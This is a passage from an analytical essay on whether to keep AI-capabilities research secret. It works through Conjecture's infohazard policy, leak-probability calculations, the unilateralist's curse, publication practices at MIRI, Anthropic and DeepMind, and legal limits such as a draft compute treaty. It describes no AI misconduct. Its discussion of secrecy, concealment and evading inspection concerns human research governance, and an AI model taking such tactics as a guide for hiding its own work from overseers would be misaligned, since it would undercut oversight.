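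Secrecy also wastes work. If three safety teams each spend six months finding a method that another group has kept secret, they waste a combined 18 months. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-2, when it largely couldn't find out how far others had got in replicating the model.

Another objection to secrecy is that it concentrates power. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that people with full access to a powerful model have an enormous advantage over those who can use only a restricted service, and that wide access lets more experts find and counter threats. Howard is arguing against the licensing of large models, so the argument applies only partly to the pipeline, which a small group is keeping secret. But if the largest companies have already found the method on their own, the group's silence keeps it only from their smaller competitors.

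Outsiders also can't assess a claim without evidence. Conjecture reported significant progress on teaching models new knowledge piece by piece but published no measurements, so readers couldn't tell whether its method was too powerful to share or didn't work. Partnership on AI sees a related problem when companies withhold parts of their research, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies are being cautious or protecting trade secrets.

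Restricted sharing answers some of these objections. An independent team can replicate the work in confidence, which should show whether the method works but will miss some of the flaws that a large readership would catch. Groups can tell each other which problems they are working on, without describing their solutions, to avoid some duplication. A deadline for deciding whether to release the method more widely limits how long a few people can keep an advantage. A group that lets nobody check its method shouldn't use the method's supposed success to raise money, recruit staff or influence policy.

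These replies justify restricting a method for some months when it would probably help the largest developers. They don't justify withholding it indefinitely, or keeping a method secret when it would help those developers little.

### Deciding about the pipeline

In case A, where the method's multiplier falls as models grow, publication would bring a large company's models forward by an average of two months at most. Small developers would gain far more and have less reason to put a large model into the pipeline, so publication would probably move some work away from black boxes. The group should publish the design, code and weights.

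The group should first run a component swap with a large open-weight model on its own machines, because the estimate for case A ranged up to about sevenfold, and examine the method's parts separately. If the division of work becomes more useful as models grow, as in the earlier example, a full paper would give the largest developers the part they want. The group could then publish only the checking model and treat the division of work as it would in case B.

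In case B, where the multiplier grows with scale, publishing the method would cause an average acceleration of up to four months. The group can instead give the method directly to the three safety teams that would take on new projects, and ask two independent researchers to replicate the results. If each team has four members, 14 outsiders will know the method. If each of them is 99.5% likely to keep it secret, the chance of a leak is 7%, which amounts to an expected acceleration of about eight days.

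| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Test bugs and experiments on the notes | Public | Public |
| The claim and the results | Public | The three teams, the two replicators and the group's funders |
| Design, failure notes and code | Public | The three teams and the two replicators, labelled amber |
| Weights | Public | The three teams and the two replicators |
| Next decision | None needed | Every two months, with a final date after a year |

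In case B the group should also timestamp its paper and store the replicators' report with it, so that it can publish both together later. If another team publishes the method, or a new product clearly uses it, the group should publish early. If the group can't yet tell which case it is in, it should begin with the arrangement for case B, because it can't reverse a publication.

The choice in case B depends on how many people need the method. If 30 teams of four had good projects, 120 people would know the method and the chance of a leak would rise to 45%. The expected acceleration would then be nearly two months, about half the acceleration from publication. The group would also have to vet and supervise every team. It should then either choose fewer recipients or consider publishing.

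## Reviewing the research and keeping it confined

In case B, the invented research group would give its design to 14 outsiders and decide every two months whether to share it more widely. It would need rules about who may learn the method, who decides, and what happens after a leak. Conjecture, the company behind Cognitive Emulation, published its own rules in July 2022, and they are detailed enough to trace a project through them.

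### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only infohazards (information that does harm if it spreads) that would bring artificial general intelligence sooner. Conjecture expected its staff to come across such information because research on making AI safe can also reveal ways to make it more capable. The policy covers code, techniques and theories that speed up training. It also covers the fact that Conjecture uses or is interested in a published technique for faster training, because revealing this would draw attention to the technique. It doesn't cover information that would only embarrass the company.

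Conjecture classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only people named on a list may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to a more loosely defined group, such as the staff of two safety organisations. Staff may discuss public projects with anyone. Conjecture advised staff to use the private level sparingly because its boundaries are vague.

Suppose four people in the invented group had developed the pipeline under these rules. The project leader would first have met the infohazard coordinator, who at Conjecture was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. They would have discussed what the project covered, what already existed in writing, who knew about it and who should know. The pipeline would have started as secret, because that is the default for any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the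 coordinator needs a good reason to refuse.

The next step is an access document, which lists everyone who knows about the project and any facts they may share more widely. Everything else is secret. The team moves its files to a folder that only those people can open, and talks in person where it can, because written messages leave a record. Team members may tell colleagues only that they work on something secret. If someone asks directly, they should admit that the company hides some of its work and explain why.

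Some months later, an engineer wants to add an outside researcher to the list. The engineer asks the project leader, then tells the rest of the team. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. Otherwise, the coordinator can still veto the addition, but should do so only because of private information about the researcher.

Moving the pipeline from secret to private requires agreement from the coordinator and everyone on the project. Publishing it requires agreement from everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering four well-known safety researchers as the outsiders: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth.

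Conjecture's employees sign nondisclosure agreements, and the company dismisses anyone who leaks deliberately, including executives. The coordinator judges whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone who knows the secret can see the process. If the coordinator is the suspect, the next person in line decides. The company promised to be lenient about honest mistakes so that staff would report them quickly.

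### Why the whole company couldn't know

Conjecture supported its strictness with a calculation, shown in the last column below. The middle column shows the same calculation for a team of four.

| Chance that each person keeps every secret | Chance that 4 people all do | Chance that 30 people all do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 74% |
| 95% | 81% | 21% |
| 90% | 66% | 4% |

Conjecture concluded that a secret known to the whole company would leak. A secret is also more likely to leak the longer it has to be kept. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping quiet for a year, the chance that 30 people all keep quiet for three years is only about 40%.

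The calculation treats everyone as equally reliable, but Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* also discusses what makes people slip. Most of the company's employees were young immigrants who socialized mostly with colleagues and talked mainly about work. Conjecture thought isolated or stressed people were more likely to break secrecy, especially if their main project was secret and their friends weren't on it. It considered giving staff a mixture of secret and open projects, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret one. Telling a friend adds one more person who might talk, but it could still make a leak less likely. If having a confidant raises each person's reliability from 95% to 97%, the chance that all five keep the secret is 86%, compared with 81% for the original four.

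### Delays, vetoes and a missing definition

Readers of the policy spotted several weaknesses. One worried that a coordinator with many projects would slow all of them down. A team might wait weeks to hear whether it could consult someone, then find that the consultation would have saved it months. The reader suggested deadlines for the coordinator:

- the same day for a question about sharing a private project with a particular person
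- two days for adding someone to a secret project
- five working days for an opinion on changing a project's level

Outside reviewers should also agree to answer within a month or so, since they tend to take months over something that needs days.

The same reader pointed out that Leahy would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, and suggested that two people should know every secret. If each person is 99% reliable, a second person lowers a four-person team's chance of keeping its secret by only about one percentage point. A second person would also help in judging whether the company is adding to the danger. Staff who can't see most of the company's work can't tell, and under these rules only the chief executive could see all of it. The second person would be a better check if the chief executive couldn't dismiss them.

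Another reader noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because they all have to agree to the release. If each person has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless release, a team of four blocks it 34% of the time, ten people 65% of the time and 30 people 96% of the time. The rule therefore makes it hardest to release the secrets that most people know, even though those are already poorly protected. The group could instead let one person decide and allow a fixed number of colleagues to overrule the decision. If it took three objections to block a release, a team of ten would wrongly block about 7% of harmless ones.

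The policy's most serious gap is that it gives little guidance on how to recognise a hazard, though it explains how to handle one. Almost any improvement could "conceivably" make AI more capable. Conjecture intended to write better guidelines after a trial of some months, but its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), another version of the document, omits the guidelines, the promise to write them, and the names of the possible outside reviewers.

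Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, proposed four tests. People should call something an infohazard only if they have strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference, that it works on real systems at scale, that the field doesn't already know it, and that it has no implications for safety. The first three are close to what the invented group has to estimate anyway. Under the fourth, a method for building legible systems could never count as an infohazard, however much it helped the largest models, because such a method always has some implications for safety. Requiring proof at scale is also a problem, because a small group lacks the resources to provide it, and the requirement would miss ideas that become powerful only when combined with others.

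A written limit would work better. For example, the group might restrict any method that would bring a large developer's models forward by more than three months on average. That would restrict case B, at up to four months, but not case A, at two. Three months is arbitrary, but colleagues can dispute a specific number, and the group can check later whether it was too cautious. A new project has no estimate yet, so the group could keep it secret until after its first carry-over test.

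### How such rules worked in practice

There is little evidence about how Conjecture's rules worked. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reports that the policy was binding on all employees. Many people had praised it, but no other organisation had publicly adopted anything similar, and only one had done so privately, as far as Conjecture knew. The retrospective doesn't mention how many projects were secret, how long approvals took or whether anything leaked. One reader had asked for a report after six months, while admitting that it might give something away. Conjecture doesn't seem to have published one.

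Beren's essay is the closest thing to a firsthand account. Beren had worked at Conjecture but doesn't name it and describes the alignment community in general, so we can't tell from the essay how well this policy worked. Beren at first thought secrecy was important, but came to believe that people should use it only in exceptional cases, such as a new technique that makes training 100 times faster.

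Beren's main complaint is the lack of feedback. Beren often heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous, then later learned that it had been in the research literature for years, with mixed results. The people who described these ideas hadn't searched the literature because they saw little point in checking the novelty of something they didn't intend to pursue. They often hadn't tested the ideas either, partly because others looked down on capabilities work. This made dangerous ideas seem much easier to find than they are.

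Beren also saw secrecy become a source of status. A person with a dangerous secret seems clever and responsible, and nobody can show that the secret is worthless. Conjecture had anticipated this problem and told staff that access to a secret was no sign of rank, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. Beren doubts that rules like this usually overcome ordinary social habits. He also warns that leaders can misuse secrecy to avoid questions, isolate employees from each other or threaten whistleblowers.

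These observations come from one person who openly set out to argue against overuse, and they include no counts. Still, the complaint about feedback suggests two easy precautions. The invented group should search the literature before it declares anything secret, and it should eventually publish a list of what it withheld so that others can judge whether the secrets were worth keeping. The timestamped papers that Wasil and colleagues propose would make such a list hard to fake.

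### When any one group can publish

Careful review inside one group doesn't help much if other groups have the same method. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each judges its value with some error, the person who overestimates it most decides for everyone. In one of their examples, a team accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most members think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

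If five groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful method safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 41%. Giving each group a veto makes it more likely that a harmless method will be withheld. The table compares three rules for deciding whether to publish, assuming that each group also misjudges 10% of harmless methods.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous method gets out | Chance that a harmless method stays secret |
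|---|---|---|
| Any one group can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position conform to some extent, for example by discussing the decision together, following a vote, or trusting their own judgement less. A group can trust its own judgement less without talking to anyone. Suppose half of all methods like the pipeline are dangerous to publish, and a group that judges its own method safe can give odds of 9 to 1 that it is right. If it then learns that four equally competent groups had the method and decided against publishing, the odds become 729 to 1 that the method is dangerous. This inference fails if the others kept quiet for commercial reasons or haven't decided yet, so the group should ask them why they haven't published, if it can.

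Majority review does well in the table partly because the five groups there make independent mistakes. Real groups may all rely on the same misleading test. If a shared mistake has a 5% chance of fooling all five, and each is still wrong 10% of the time overall, a majority approves a dangerous method about 5% of the time instead of 0.9%. When each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right, voting raises the error rate, just as it does for a step that a model usually gets wrong. If each has a 60% chance of error, a majority is wrong 68% of the time. Reviewers who use different tests are therefore more useful than extra reviewers who read the same summary.

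Reviewers also have to learn about the method, which makes a leak more likely. Beren expects any small circle of trusted experts to become overloaded with requests. A majority can't bind a group that never joined the arrangement, so if a sixth group has the method and publishes it, the other five have only delayed its release.

People outside the arrangement may also hear about a method and think it harmless. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* argues that researchers shouldn't rely on their own opinion of whether a method is harmless, because they disagree widely about what is dangerous and nobody knows who is right. If each of them shares whatever seems harmless, the one dangerous idea will probably get out. The post proposes that people keep quiet about anything they know only because someone shared it with a warning that it was dangerous. In a looser version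 from the discussion, they keep quiet only until they would have found it themselves. Someone who would have needed eight months to invent the pipeline could discuss it after eight months.

The rule helps the invented group by making it safer to consult people who disagree with them. It is hard to follow honestly, though, because a confidential idea can influence a researcher's work until they rediscover it and believe they found it independently.

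### What other organisations do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted secrecy by default four years before Conjecture. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that most new results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a particular benefit to safety. He wanted to prevent harm, and also to let researchers think without first asking whether each idea was safe to share. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that this line of research had largely failed. Outsiders had seen too little of it to tell whether more criticism would have helped. MIRI has since shifted most of its effort to policy and public communication, so the 2018 secrecy rule matters less now, though MIRI may still hold unpublished results from that time.

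In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It does publish much of its safety research, and has described weighing each release case by case, with a formal review for difficult ones. But separating capabilities research from safety research can't identify every dual-use result. For example, other researchers used Anthropic's safety research on induction heads to design H3.

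In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind, which used to publish a great deal, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that authors had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. The main aim was apparently to protect Google's lead. If progress reduces the compute developers need six- to tenfold a year, other developers would reduce theirs by a factor of about 2.4 to 3.2 during such an embargo, so a method that halves the compute needed might be worth little to them by the time it appeared.

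These accounts come from the three organisations' announcements or from journalists' reports. None of the three has published enough for outsiders to check how it applies its rules in 2026.

### Telling caution from competition

A method that would greatly strengthen the largest models is dangerous to publish and valuable to keep secret, so companies often have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold it. When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it hid the model's full chain of thought and listed competitive advantage among its reasons, along with user experience and the possibility of monitoring the model.

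An outsider can learn more from cases where the two motives conflict. Suppose a company finds that its model fails a safety test more often than a competitor's. Publishing this wouldn't make any model more capable, so the only reason to withhold it would be commercial. The *Financial Times*'s sources said that Google DeepMind had become reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look bad. Conjecture's written policy avoided this problem by excluding damage to the company's reputation from its definition of a hazard.

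Another useful case is a profitable method that is harmless because it hardly helps the largest developers, as in case A. A cautious company would publish it, while a purely commercial one might not.

If a company withholds a method but trains its own largest model with it, the company still strengthens a large black box. Secrecy may then slow a race between companies, but it does not reduce reliance on that model. The company could still be acting out of caution if it really believes that its competitors would be more reckless.

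The most direct check is to let someone without a financial interest review the company's decisions. An auditor could take 20 papers the company withheld, read the reasons staff recorded at the time, and see whether a competitor's safety team or a government agency received any of the papers in confidence. A company that refuses every such check may still be cautious, but outsiders have no good reason to assume so.

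### How secrets get out

Conjecture designed its rules to prevent accidental leaks and covered spying in a separate security policy. Its examples are ordinary situations. At a coffee break, an employee hears another researcher describe an idea close to a secret project. Conjecture advises the employee to listen and say nothing about the project, even if the two may never meet again. Someone deletes a sensitive paragraph from a document before sharing it, but the paragraph is still in the editing history. An employee is tempted to tell a romantic partner about a secret, which would in effect require every colleague to trust that partner too.

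A warning can also give a secret away. If a stranger at a conference is publicly discussing an idea like the pipeline, asking them to stop suggests that the idea works. Conjecture told staff to approach such a person only if they were confident they could do so without revealing anything, and otherwise to consult the coordinator. One reader of the policy suggested that teams prepare statements in advance and have people who know the secret check them for hints. This seems better than having an engineer improvise.

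Pilz and colleagues think such advances now spread mainly through people who change jobs and take what they know with them. A nondisclosure agreement can protect the invented group's 3,000 training examples fairly well, because a former employee would have to copy the files. It is much less effective at protecting the knowledge that dividing a repair into four tasks works. The employee can't forget this, and a new employer may benefit even if the employee never mentions it but chooses the right experiment first. California, where many of the largest developers are based, also generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

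Conjecture's policy names successors for the coordinator but doesn't say who controls the secrets if the company closes. Leahy announced in March 2026 that it would close. The invented group should name an outside person or institution to hold its access documents and make the remaining decisions if it closes.

Products can also reveal how they work. Users of o1-preview could see that it spent a long time reasoning before it answered, even though OpenAI hid most of the text. In January 2025, four months after o1-preview was released, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a similar model. DeepSeek may already have been working on the method, so the timing doesn't prove that it learned the method from the product. If the invented group sold its pipeline as a service and showed customers the numbered lists and the reasons for each change, the customers could work out most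 of the design in an afternoon.

The last danger is theft. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models, so better security there wouldn't have prevented the theft. This supports Conjecture's advice to keep secret projects out of writing, though unwritten results are harder to check and easier to lose. Four people can't come close to providing the nation-state-level security Leahy calls for, but they can at least keep the design on a few computers that aren't connected to the internet and avoid discussing it in ordinary chat programs.

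### Restricting the research by law

Voluntary rules don't bind anyone who rejects them, so some people want governments to restrict the research itself. One precedent is US law on nuclear weapons, which treats information about their design as secret even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government gave up about six months later, after other people had reached the same conclusions and a newspaper had printed a letter containing similar information.

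Existing export rules would do little to confine a method like the pipeline. They can restrict the transfer of some unpublished technology to foreigners, but the US rules generally don't cover published research or basic research intended for publication. A researcher can therefore often avoid the rules by publishing the method.

MIRI's researchers went much further in November 2025 with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, monitor those above 10²², and track AI chips to enforce these limits. The coalition would also prohibit research that moves AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to enforce, including work on more efficient training.

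The draft restricts research because better methods weaken any limit on compute. If methods become six to ten times more efficient each year, then after two years a model trained just below the limit could do what once took 36 to 100 times as much compute. Progress would probably be slower under the treaty, since developers couldn't run large experiments or gain from methods that work best at scale. But even slow progress would eventually make the limit too high.

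The obvious objection to the AI treaty is that it would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but researchers need neither chips nor a data centre to develop an idea until they test it. The smallest model in the invented group's carry-over test takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations, which a single modern AI chip, working at 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, would finish in about three and a half days. No plausible inspection system would detect that. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after ratifying it. The AI treaty would rely partly on interviews with researchers and on protection for whistleblowers, which might expose a large secret laboratory but would probably miss three people with a rented computer.

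Supporters of a ban can answer that it doesn't have to catch everyone. Most progress comes from well-paid teams that publish, recruit openly and use a lot of compute, and few of them would continue if the work were a crime. This is a good reply if the aim is to slow the field for some years, but it is much weaker if one undetected discovery would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The other main objection concerns scientific freedom. A law against making AI more efficient would need a clearer standard than "conceivably", or it could cover a large part of computer science. Officials would have to read researchers' drafts to decide which were legal, and a government could use that power against critics or to favour its own companies. American courts are also reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. Safety research would also suffer, because a method for building legible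 systems may look much like a method for building stronger ones. A narrower law could cover only large paid projects and exempt theory and small experiments, but it would miss groups like the invented one.

A treaty like MIRI's would change the dilemma for that group. The group's 8-billion-parameter model is already close to the limit, so no company could legally apply the method to a much larger model. But the single model that matches the pipeline would be illegal, so the treaty's inspectors would have good reason to forbid the method as a way around the limit.
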